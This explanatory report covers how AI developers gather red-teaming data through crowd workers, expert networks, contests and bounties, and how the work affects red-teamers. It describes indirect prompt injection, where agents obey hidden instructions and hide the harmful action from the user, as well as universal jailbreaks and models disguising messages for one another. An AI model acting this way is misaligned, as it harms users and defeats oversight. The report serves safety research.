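| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) |

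One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, one person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100, but gave the same request 0 when it was worded differently.

Both percentages probably overstate how unstable people's opinions are. PRISM participants rated up to four opening replies side by side, so the same greeting could deserve a different score depending on the replies shown with it. The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people's ratings of only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. Even on the three equivalent pairs, about 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

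In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers could not predict from people's demographics, politics or psychology who would be inconsistent, so a laboratory could not have screened these annotators out in advance.

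Some of this inconsistency may simply be noise. People get tired, misread prompts and click carelessly, and filtering should remove the resulting errors. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content. They also argue that ordinary models of noise don't predict errors that lean towards leniency.

But careless answers can shift the average in one direction on a scale with fixed ends. Someone who places the slider at random will average 50. If careful raters give a set of prompts 80, a person who answers 43% of them at random will average about 67, 13 points lower. If most of the prompts are clearly harmful, random answers alone could therefore produce the whole gap, and the filtered ratings would be the better ones.

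An annotator who rates every prompt 100 without reading it passes the consistency test, so some of those who passed the filter may have been severe rather than careful. The 18.6% is therefore good evidence that the choice of filter matters, but not that the filtered labels are more accurate. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

Asking labellers the same question twice can help separate noise from sincere disagreement. If each yes-or-no label has a 5% chance of being a slip, a person will contradict their own earlier answer on 9.5% of repeated items (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), and two people with identical views will differ just as often. Disagreement well above that level must come from different opinions or different readings of the question. A laboratory that wants to know what the public thinks should keep the differences of opinion and clarify any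 ambiguous questions.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for behaviour such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Filtering by behaviour avoids excluding people for unusual opinions, but it can still change the make-up of the pool. The filter removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latino raters. A laboratory that has balanced its pool may need to recruit replacements after filtering.

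### Red teaming in other languages

STAR's attackers used only English, and PRISM recruited only English speakers. *Anecdoctoring* (2025), a paper on automated red teaming, describes this reliance on English as a general pattern and links it to differences in safety between languages. Translating English attacks costs little, but *Anecdoctoring* argues that it is inadequate for disinformation because false claims vary between cultures as well as languages. A red-teaming practitioner similarly told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that multilingual is not the same as multicultural. For example, translating an American vaccine rumour into Hausa won't reveal how a model handles a rumour that people in northern Nigeria believe.

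For *Going PLACES* (2026), Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues recruited red-teamers where they lived. They worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India, deliberately avoiding India's largest cities. Each university could recruit up to 200 students and 15 staff to supervise them over 12 weeks, and funding averaged $120–150 per person. The red-teamers tested models that generate images from text, not chatbots.

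Participants attended workshops on AI safety and discussed how a model might misunderstand local symbols and metaphors. They then wrote prompts, often mixing a local language with English, as many people there do in everyday speech. For each prompt, they saw 12 images from several models and could submit any they found harmful, with an explanation for a supervisor to check.

524 people submitted 26,139 failures. An earlier online contest that used the same kind of interface, but did not recruit by region, had collected 3,025 failures from 104 people. The new prompts covered a wider range of cultures and languages. Some failures, including images that broke religious norms or contained ominous symbols, did not fit existing lists of harms. For example, some Nigerian participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft.

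The researchers repeatedly encouraged participants to draw on local life, so some of the variety comes from coaching rather than recruitment. The participants were also university students, who can't represent a whole country. The project is good evidence that local red-teamers find failures a distant team would be unlikely to recognise, but it can't show how many people in each country would consider them failures.

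The cat's eye would be difficult to use as training data. A developer that treats annotators as an extension of its own judgement would probably find nothing about cats in its policy and discard the example. One that treats their judgements as evidence would next ask a larger sample of Nigerians whether they share the objection. A developer that gives the public authority has to decide which public, since the same model may serve both Nigeria and Britain. If a preference model is trained on both countries' labels without knowing where a user lives, it will learn a compromise that is too cautious for one country and not cautious enough for the other. Telling the model the user's country would help with that, but not with disagreement within a country. In PRISM's American sample, even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they compared it with up to three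 others.

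## How do laboratories bring in experts and the public?

Some judgements of harm depend more on specialist knowledge than on a person's values. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues could not be sure that Anthropic's crowd workers knew enough to judge answers about bombs or drugs. A worker without the right training may judge a dramatic recipe that would never work to be more harmful than a dull but accurate one. When the researchers reverse the label, so that the reply judged less harmful counts as the better one, the comparison teaches the preference model to favour the accurate recipe, which is the opposite of what the laboratory wants.

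The workers also did not cover some subjects. Their most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, dishonest conduct and bullying, all of which a layperson can recognise. Anthropic had trained its models on Python code as well as ordinary text, but the researchers saw no attacks that asked for a harmful program. The instructions did not mention code, because the researchers wanted workers to use their imagination. The researchers later thought that a group with more domain experts might have tried such attacks.

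Ganguli and colleagues suggested two remedies. Specialist organisations could attack the models, or crowd workers could flag attacks that needed an expert to judge. Flagging would cost little, but it works only if workers recognise which attacks they can't judge themselves. Laboratories have since turned to specialists for hazardous subjects, and they also use competitions and bounties to collect attacks from a wider public.

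### How an expert campaign runs

A red-teaming campaign at OpenAI begins with a threat model, which Ahmad and colleagues describe as a set of questions about what could go wrong, who could suffer, and who or what could cause it. Staff draft the questions from early test results, past policy problems and the ways they expect people to use the model. The outside experts then narrow or extend the list. In the natural sciences, for example, testers ask whether the model makes dangerous work faster, cheaper, more accurate or possible with less training. That is harder to judge than whether a reply sounds harmful, because correct information from a chemistry textbook could alarm a crowd worker without telling a would-be poisoner anything new.

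The threat model helps determine whom OpenAI invites. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model could act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, knowledge of misinformation and biased portrayals mattered more. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a campaign for o1, a family of models with improved reasoning. The campaign covered jailbreaks (ways to get past a model's safeguards), plans for real-world attacks, natural science, and AI research. Scientists also tested how well o1 could develop protocols for biological experiments.

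OpenAI next chooses which version of the model to provide and how testers will reach it. Testers with API access can send many prompts by script, while those using the finished product see what an ordinary user would see. OpenAI also has feedback platforms that can show several replies side by side, with set questions about them. These platforms produce the data closest to RLHF comparisons, but their fixed tasks leave testers less room for discoveries.

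Each tester then writes up the findings, usually in a set format. A record may contain the conversation, the kind of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for it. A crowd worker's click shows only which of two replies was worse, but an expert can explain that a protocol leaves out a crucial step or that an odd-looking answer would work.

A preference model learns from comparisons, so before a laboratory can train one on an expert's report about a single reply, it has to generate other replies to the same prompt and decide which is better. Whoever decides must understand the expert's reasons well enough to apply them. Ahmad and colleagues expect such judgements to require more knowledge as models improve.

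### What testers can learn from each version

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access.

| Version tested | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot without safeguards | Dangerous abilities before the model learns to refuse | Abilities that later training brings out, and the safety of the final product |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether refusals hold, and abilities gained in post-training | The safety of the final product |
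| Unreleased model with safeguards inside and around it | Whether filters and other outside defences work | Monitoring and enforcement that may start only at release |
| Released product | The full set of defences that users face | Any problem in time to stop the release |

Suppose a virologist asks for help with a dangerous experiment. The early snapshot may answer, and she can judge how good the answer is. The released product may refuse, which shows that its safeguards blocked her request but not whether the model could have given a useful answer. If someone later finds a way past the refusal, the snapshot test will help the laboratory estimate how serious the breach is.

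A snapshot can also make a model look less capable than it is. Models without post-training are harder to use and less helpful, so an expert may conclude that a model lacks some knowledge when it has failed to follow the question. OpenAI sometimes lets testers try several versions during a campaign, which reduces this risk. But early snapshots are non-standard and take extra engineering work to run.

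Attacks on later versions of a model usually make more useful training data than attacks on an early snapshot, because ordinary safety training would remove many of the snapshot's failures anyway.

### OpenAI's open call

OpenAI used to select outside experts separately before each major release. It replaced this with a standing Red Teaming Network, from which it could choose people for particular projects (OpenAI, 2023). The network's open call, which closed on 1 December 2023, listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, cybersecurity, child safety, law, anthropology and linguistics.

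OpenAI's published criteria were expertise or experience in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety, no conflicts of interest and fluency in more than one language. The company also wanted people from many countries and from underrepresented groups. It did not require technical ability or experience with AI.

OpenAI had screened its InstructGPT contractors for agreement with its own researchers, but it wanted network members for knowledge that those researchers lacked. This puts the members in the role that Coyne calls evidence. A career in biology is a good reason to trust someone's judgement of an answer about biology, but it is a weaker sign that they will be good at attacking a model. The published criteria included no test of that skill.

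OpenAI promised to pay members for their time on projects, though the call gave no rates. Members worked under non-disclosure agreements, and their findings could remain confidential indefinitely. Members could still publish their own research.

Some members of OpenAI's expert network might work only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's crowd workers completed at least ten conversations an hour. At that rate, an expert working ten hours a year would produce about 100 conversations, and OpenAI would need roughly 390 such experts to match the 38,961 attacks Anthropic collected. Experts who stop to check a protocol or explain a risk rating will be much slower. Such a network can find new dangers and supply difficult test questions, but it is too small to be the main source of training comparisons.

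### Hiring specialist firms

A laboratory can also hire an organisation that already has experts. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon's technical report, names four outside partners and describes their methods.

Amazon hired ActiveFence, a company with more than 150 specialists in AI safety and content moderation, to test areas such as hate speech, political misinformation and extremism. ActiveFence wrote over 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories. This work was fairly close to what Anthropic's crowd workers did, and it produced enough prompts to be useful for training.

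A team at Deloitte, formerly the firm Gryphon Scientific, asked a model 30 questions to test whether its scientific knowledge could help someone develop or use a biological weapon. The team graded the replies for accuracy and for usefulness to an attacker, which few crowd workers could have judged, and probed further when a reply looked worrying.

Thirty questions are too few to show that dangerous answers are rare. If a model passed 30 questions drawn at random from what attackers might ask, its true failure rate could still be almost 10% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Experts choose questions for their importance, not at random, so a short list may still catch the most serious problems.

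The Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University tested the models' knowledge of chemistry, partly with automated methods. It used a list of 39 hazardous chemicals, including controlled drugs and chemical weapons, and a list of 362 common ones. One test used 1,810 prompts, five for each common chemical, to check whether the models gave the correct hazard ratings. This test measures knowledge of safety information more than willingness to help an attacker.

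Nemesys Insights ran exercises on the illicit acquisition and use of radioactive and nuclear material. Eight experts in two teams drafted and refined plans for two scenarios over six hours. The firm then used set prompts and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Planning exercises can reveal a danger that no single reply would show, because a model may contribute a little to each of many steps. But with only two teams, the experts' own skill could easily account for the quality of a plan.

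Amazon chose these partners partly for their work with other AI developers. Their experience saves time and can make results easier to compare, but developers who use the same partners may share blind spots.

### Contests with open entry

In a competition, the organisers set the targets and let a wide range of people attack them for points or prizes. The results show who is good at attacking, so the organisers don't have to predict it. The screening tests for crowd workers failed to measure this skill.

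In August 2023, AI companies provided their models for a public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON, an annual hackers' conference in Las Vegas. In a post for the White House, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called it the first public event of its kind. NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers* lists models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The data vendor Scale AI built the testing platform.

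The Generative AI Red Team Challenge at DEF CON 31 drew 2,244 participants over two and a half days, according to the organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. They had 17,469 conversations across 21 challenges and exchanged 164,208 messages, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* (the headline slightly overstates the message count). KQED reported that participants could earn 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group.

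Austin Carson, one of the event's organisers, told KQED that people from different backgrounds think and use language in different ways. The participants included 220 community college students. However, participants averaged about eight conversations each, which left little time to develop a difficult attack, so the event was better suited to finding common weaknesses than rare ones. The news site CyberScoop concluded that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems.

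CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, by a prize winner, describes a later DEF CON challenge in which entrants had to find major flaws missing from the model card, a document that states what a model should be able to do. Each entry had to show a pattern rather than an isolated failure, so it was closer to an expert's written finding than to a crowd worker's successful conversation.

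HackAPrompt, an online contest in 2023, set ten challenges with defences that the organisers believed were robust. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports that competitors solved nine within the first few days, but nobody solved the tenth. Competitors could experiment in a practice area before submitting their best attempts. They wrote most prompts by hand, although some teams built software to share and test them.

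Two later contests targeted agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email, web browsers and payment services. The security company Gray Swan AI ran both with the UK AI Security Institute and several leading laboratories. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier one, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, some unreleased, to break rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model showed each targeted behaviour at least once.

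An automated judge gave most of the verdicts in that contest, and experts at the UK institute could review appeals. Appeals correct only wrongly rejected attacks, because an entrant who wrongly gets credit for a success has no reason to complain. The organisers used a stricter automated judge when they later selected attacks for a test set.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest about indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or web page, and the agent obeys them. In the contest, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and left no sign of it in its final message to the user.

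The reported success rate in these contests depends heavily on what counts as an attempt.

| Contest | Unit counted | Total | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | Practice prompts | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% |
| HackAPrompt | Formal submissions | 41,596 | 34,641 | 83% |
| Agent contest, 2025 | Attempts | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | About 3.4% |
| Prompt injection contest | Chats | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |
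| Prompt injection contest | Formal submissions | 67,634 | 8,648 | 12.8% |

HackAPrompt's 83% success rate is high because people practised first and mostly submitted prompts that had already worked. In the prompt injection contest, a chat was judged only if the entrant submitted it, so the 3.2% excludes any successful chats that entrants didn't submit. The agent contest's organisers also calculated a rate per user session of 12.7%.

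Even a low success rate can be a problem when attackers can easily try many times. In the prompt injection contest, success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 139 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.5, and about eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers differ in skill and learn as they go, so these estimates are rough.

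Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and varied their order to make the comparison fairer. Timing can also distort results. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 agent contest late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

The prize money was small for the amount of data it produced. The 2025 contest offered $171,800, or about $2.80 for each successful attack, and the prompt injection contest offered $40,000, or about $4.60. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation in 2022, which is roughly $4.30 to $5.40 per success at the 35% success rate the workers reported. These figures exclude the cost of running the platform and models, and the tasks were very different, so the comparison can't show which method is cheaper. Open contests can, however, attract people whom an hourly rate would not.

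Prizes can also encourage repetition. The 2025 contest rewarded the total number of successes as well as speed and being first. Its organisers found clusters of almost identical attacks that worked across at least five behaviours. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but a copy with one changed word would have remained. They also note that a few skilled entrants disproportionately influenced the results, as a minority of prolific workers did at Anthropic.

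Gray Swan now holds the prompt injection contest regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists one round in late 2025 and five more between early 2026 and August. Reflection is also helping to fund a three-week public bounty for attacks on agent systems already in use. Regular rounds with new scenarios and models make it harder for developers to prepare for one fixed set of attacks.

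### Bounties and tighter vetting

A bounty's rules limit which failures earn a reward, and can exclude those the company considers unimportant. OpenAI has run a bounty for ordinary security flaws since April 2023 and had rewarded 409 by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That month, OpenAI (2026) added a public bounty for safety and abuse risks. Its rules, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, exclude jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat information easily found online. In 2022, Anthropic paid crowd workers to draw out offensive replies, many of which would probably not qualify under these rules.

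Anthropic's bounties have focused on universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of dangerous questions. The company first invited participants and later took applications, as Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* explains. One programme tested its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that filters out jailbreak attempts according to written rules. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* quotes Anthropic's estimate that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. That is about 16 hours each, for a reward of up to $15,000.

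In February 2025, Anthropic held a week-long public challenge with eight levels, each requiring an answer to a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chats from 339 participants. Four teams won a total of $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a single universal jailbreak. Anthropic then offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system, first to people from its earlier programme (Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

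Bounties on biology have stricter entry rules. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2025), announced that July, offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to ten questions on biology and chemistry. Participants came from a vetted list of trusted red-teamers or had to apply, and a non-disclosure agreement covered all their prompts and findings. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) kept these terms but also required the prompt to avoid triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the ten questions to five, all on biology. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

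Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Anthropic shows its biology questions only to people it has accepted into the program, and they may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it.

The laboratories use these applications mainly to check whether a person can be trusted. OpenAI asks for a name, affiliation and experience, and participants need little knowledge of biology because the company supplies the questions. Anthropic also grades the answers itself, using a rubric for detail and accuracy. People who are good at jailbreaking can therefore take part even if they cannot tell whether an answer is dangerous.

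The restrictions make sense because a successful participant has both a working jailbreak and the dangerous answers it produced. But the restrictions also keep out skilled attackers who lack a track record or won't sign the agreement. Anthropic partly makes up for this with a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks related to biological threats, described in its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

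If nobody claims a bounty, the defence may be strong, or the reward may be too low to attract good attackers. Someone with a 5% chance of winning $25,000 can expect $1,250 on average, or less than $16 an hour if the attempt takes 80 hours, and will most likely earn nothing. A laboratory therefore needs to know how many capable people tried, and for how long, before it treats an unclaimed reward as evidence of safety.

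In cybersecurity, dangerous requests often look the same as professional ones, since a consultant testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into it may ask a model for the same help. Anthropic blocks this kind of work in Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are trustworthy. Vetting would then determine who can use the model for professional security work, as well as who can test it.

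Anthropic invites security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and has drafted a scale for rating them from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. For example, a jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, before it became public in December 2021 would have received a high rating. One that lets a model find it today would receive a 0, because every scanner already detects it. A simple attack success rate would count each as one success.

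### What happens to the results

*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* gives the clearest account of how outside red-teaming leads to training data. When evaluations or red-teaming reveal a weak area, Amazon's staff collect examples with a similar meaning for later rounds of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. So the attacks influence what the model learns, but the original transcripts may never enter training. The paper does not separate the effect of outside firms from that of Amazon's own red team.

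In the examples OpenAI has published, expert campaigns mostly led to tests and safeguards, as with DALL-E 3. For instance, testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, and staff then built evaluations of whether one model could disguise a message and another could recover it.

Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the DEF CON organisers gave their data to the Congressional AI Caucus and to the White House's science and technology office. Policymakers could therefore draw on it, but it is unclear whether any of the companies trained on it.

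HackAPrompt's data is public, so anyone can train on it. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) used the practice prompts to study classifiers that recognise attacks. The researchers replaced the contest's target phrase with random strings, which should stop a classifier from relying on that phrase to spot attacks. This is a documented use of the data in machine learning, but for a separate filter rather than RLHF.

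The organisers of the 2025 agent contest turned 4,700 of its attacks into a test set. They ran these against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most models broke the rules on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. The organisers planned to keep the leaderboard private so that developers could not tune their models to known attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 attacks from the prompt injection contest for a similar test set. They gave each partner laboratory all the data on attacks against its own models and against open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Government institutes in Britain and the United States received the full dataset. The stated purpose was research on robustness, which could include training. A laboratory that trained on its share would have seen some of the test attacks in advance, so new rounds with new scenarios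 provide a fairer test.

Outsiders can learn even less about whether laboratories train on bounty submissions. Anthropic's terms allow it to use submissions for "safety research, model development, and related purposes", but this does not establish that it has trained on them. The programme tests classifiers that are separate from the chat model, so Anthropic could use a successful jailbreak to improve those classifiers without adding it to RLHF. OpenAI's confidentiality rules for its biology bounties bar participants from revealing what they submitted, and only OpenAI can disclose whether it trained a later model on those submissions.

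## What does the work do to the people who do it?

Red-teamers see much of the same disturbing material as content moderators, who decide whether to remove posts that other people wrote, but red-teamers also have to help produce it. They imagine what a malicious person would want, write as that person, press the model until it complies and then document the result. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls the skill this takes an "antagonistic imagination".

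Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that playing this part carries risks of its own. They cite research on American veterans, in which those who had killed people in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after the researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen. Red-teamers hurt nobody and know they are talking to a program. But in a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants who gave electric shocks to a simulated learner showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text, but did not disappear.

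Pendse and colleagues' comparisons make the risk plausible, but because they did not study red-teamers directly, they can't show how common or serious the harm is.

### Studies of red-teamers

There is little direct research. Between June and August 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (*AURA*, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming.

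Participants described guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and a constant sense of being on guard. One red-teamer had read white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers used language. The researchers found that the better people were at making a model produce something harmful, the worse they could feel about themselves for doing it.

The survey found milder effects on average than the interviews did. Participants rated their sleep 3.46 out of 5 on average, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. People with more weekly exposure tended to sleep worse (a correlation of about 0.36). These figures combine all three kinds of work, so they can't show whether red-teamers fared better or worse than moderators. The red-teamers also had less exposure, with a median of 15 hours a week, while 61% of all participants spent 30 to 40 hours a week on such content.

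Most of these people had better jobs than the typical crowd worker. About 78% were full-time employees, and all reported access to professional support such as therapy, though only five of the nine red-teamers had used it.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured people's feelings immediately before and after an attack session. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who often face prejudice from people who consider those universities inferior. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a commercial chatbot express this prejudice. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

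| Measure | Change after the session | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | Below 0.001 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 | Below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | | 0.24 |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | | 0.71 |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, an effect size of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of participants became more distressed. The evidence for the fall in group esteem is much weaker, because with six independent measures and no real effects, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

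Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, who recommended follow-up support. One had a pounding heart, and others felt ashamed or feared that their lives would not turn out well. Yet 14 participants said the session was too short. Some were proud of a successful attack even though the reply had hurt them, and some felt relieved when the chatbot refused. A man whose attacks all failed was ashamed that he had repeatedly tried to make the chatbot call people like him inferior.

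The study had no comparison group that read the same replies without writing the attacks, so it can't separate the effect of writing attacks from the effect of reading the replies. It also did not track participants' scores over the following days, although nobody reported lasting distress. The researchers excluded seven applicants with possible symptoms of trauma, so an unscreened group might react more strongly. But the participants were attacking their own group, and people who attack a model on less personal subjects might react less strongly.

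Like STAR's findings, these results are a reason to recruit members of a targeted group as judges rather than attackers. As judges, they would still read the insults, but they would not have to draw on their own experiences to elicit them.

### Protection for attackers and reviewers

Before collecting red-team attacks in 2022, Anthropic consulted people who had managed the safety of workers exposed to harmful content at large technology companies. Ganguli and colleagues warned attackers about what they might see and told them to choose only topics within their risk tolerance. They also encouraged attackers to take breaks, limit their hours and alternate with less harmful tasks.

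Several of the strongest protections applied only to the people who reviewed other workers' attacks. Reviewers saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it. They earned at least $20 an hour with no quota, and they shared a Slack channel with the researchers and were in contact with them every day. Anthropic reserved this task for Upwork freelancers it knew well, because it considered reviewing potentially riskier than attacking.

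That seems to conflict with Pendse and colleagues' emphasis on the strain of playing the attacker, but choice may explain the difference. Anthropic's attackers chose their own subjects, while reviewers had to deal with whatever a stranger thought of. Red-teamers who are assigned topics lack that choice and still have to play the attacker.

For Sparrow, DeepMind had an ethical review, paid participants a living wage, limited the sensitive topics they had to handle and let them skip tasks without penalty. Skipping without penalty matters most to people paid by the task, who lose money if they aren't paid for the time they spend reading a warning and deciding to skip.

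Kim and colleagues provided much closer support. Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress over a video call, and participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay. One stopped ten minutes early. After the attacks, participants had a guided breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing, and received details of free counselling. The attacks took up only 30–38% of the session, which lasted 120 to 150 minutes. A laboratory that paid for the same level of care would collect far fewer attacks per paid hour.

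Cheaper measures might also help. Pendse and colleagues borrow several from actors, who use "de-roling" exercises to separate themselves from a character after a performance. A red-teamer could use a separate computer profile for attacks and talk to colleagues afterwards about how the role felt. Managers could vary people's projects and employ former red-teamers to notice signs of distress. Pendse and colleagues suggest these measures because they have worked in other professions, but the researchers did not test them on red-teamers.

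One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees found it reassuring to send prompts from a prepared list, because someone else had thought of them. Prepared lists would suit routine testing, but they are less suitable for collecting new attacks, because the laboratory is paying workers to invent them.

### What Anthropic's survey measured

Ganguli and colleagues report that their red-teamers enjoyed the task and did not experience significant negative emotions. They based this on surveys and informal feedback, but the only scores they published come from the reviewers. Fifteen reviewers gave 49 responses, rating ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very").

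| Feeling | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Attentive | 1.73 |
| Active | 1.33 |
| Alert | 1.02 |
| Determined | 0.98 |
| Inspired | 0.92 |
| Upset | 0.31 |
| Ashamed | 0.24 |
| Nervous | 0.24 |
| Afraid | 0.24 |
| Hostile | 0.16 |

The written comments were also positive, and one reviewer called the tasks "so fun". But the survey was optional, and the researchers sent it by hand through the project's Slack channel, so responses were sporadic. Anyone who found the work upsetting and left would not have answered later rounds. The researchers removed names from the responses, but people who want more work may still hesitate to complain to the company that provides it.

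A low average can also hide a few bad experiences. The average of 0.31 for "upset" could come from 15 of the 49 responses being 1 and the rest 0, or from three being the maximum of 4, one being 3 and the rest 0.

The survey is reasonable evidence that most of a small group of reviewers coped well when they had hourly pay, close contact with researchers and the right to skip. It provides little information about the Mechanical Turk workers who carried out most of the attacks, many of whom had none of these.

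### Contractors' complaints about AI training work

Most reporting from 2025 and 2026 on data vendors' contractors covers AI training work in general. Red-teamers hired through the same platforms may face the same conditions, but the reports rarely identify them.

The news site Bianet interviewed a communications specialist who had worked through a vendor on a project for a leading AI laboratory. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she received no pay for tasks that ran over. Meanwhile, the number of workers on the project tripled. She went from billing 20 hours a week to billing three hours in total over her last two weeks, and she wasn't paid for the time she spent waiting for tasks. Her colleagues worried that a single poor rating could get them removed. A confidentiality clause kept her from giving her real name.

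Another contractor had worked for the Russian company Yandex for two years when his team of 30 learned by email, with no advance notice, that their project was over. These are two people's accounts, and neither described red teaming, but similar complaints about pay and control have reached the courts.

In December 2024, Steve McKinney, a former contractor, sued Scale AI in California. His complaint alleged that the company took regular screenshots of workers' computers, reduced their pay when tasks exceeded its time estimates and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. He argued that this degree of control made them employees, who are entitled to a minimum wage and overtime. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by the law firm King & Siegel, reports that Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million settlement while denying liability, and that a court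 gave preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026.

Bianet includes psychological harm among the claims that Scale AI settled. King & Siegel say the settled claims were about wages and hours, and treat the case about disturbing material as separate. Their account is more detailed and names the case, so the settlement should not count as evidence that Scale AI compensated people for psychological harm.

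Clarkson Law Firm, which represents workers in several of these cases, also sued Surge AI in May 2025. Bianet reports that the claims include wage theft and treating employees as contractors. It also reports that Mercor faced several lawsuits in April 2026 after a security breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers.

### The lawsuit closest to red teaming

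A separate case, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, concerns work that is much closer to red teaming. Six contractors who had worked on Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, filed it in a federal court in California on 17 January 2025, according to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*. Workforce Bulletin, a law firm's blog for employers, describes their claims of PTSD, depression, anxiety and moral injury (the distress that can follow from acting against one's own values). Some said they had to talk with an AI system about disturbing scenarios for hours at a time while it kept asking follow-up questions.

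Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to 'Depraved' Content* reports that the contractors also alleged that nobody had warned them about the material and that they never received the promised counselling. Scale AI disputes the lawsuit. Its spokesman told Inc. that training models to prevent abusive content was critical to safety and that the company did not accept projects that might include child sexual abuse material. According to Daboom's *Цена прогресса*, a Russian article based on reporting by The Register, he also said that workers received warnings and psychological support and could refuse a task at any time.

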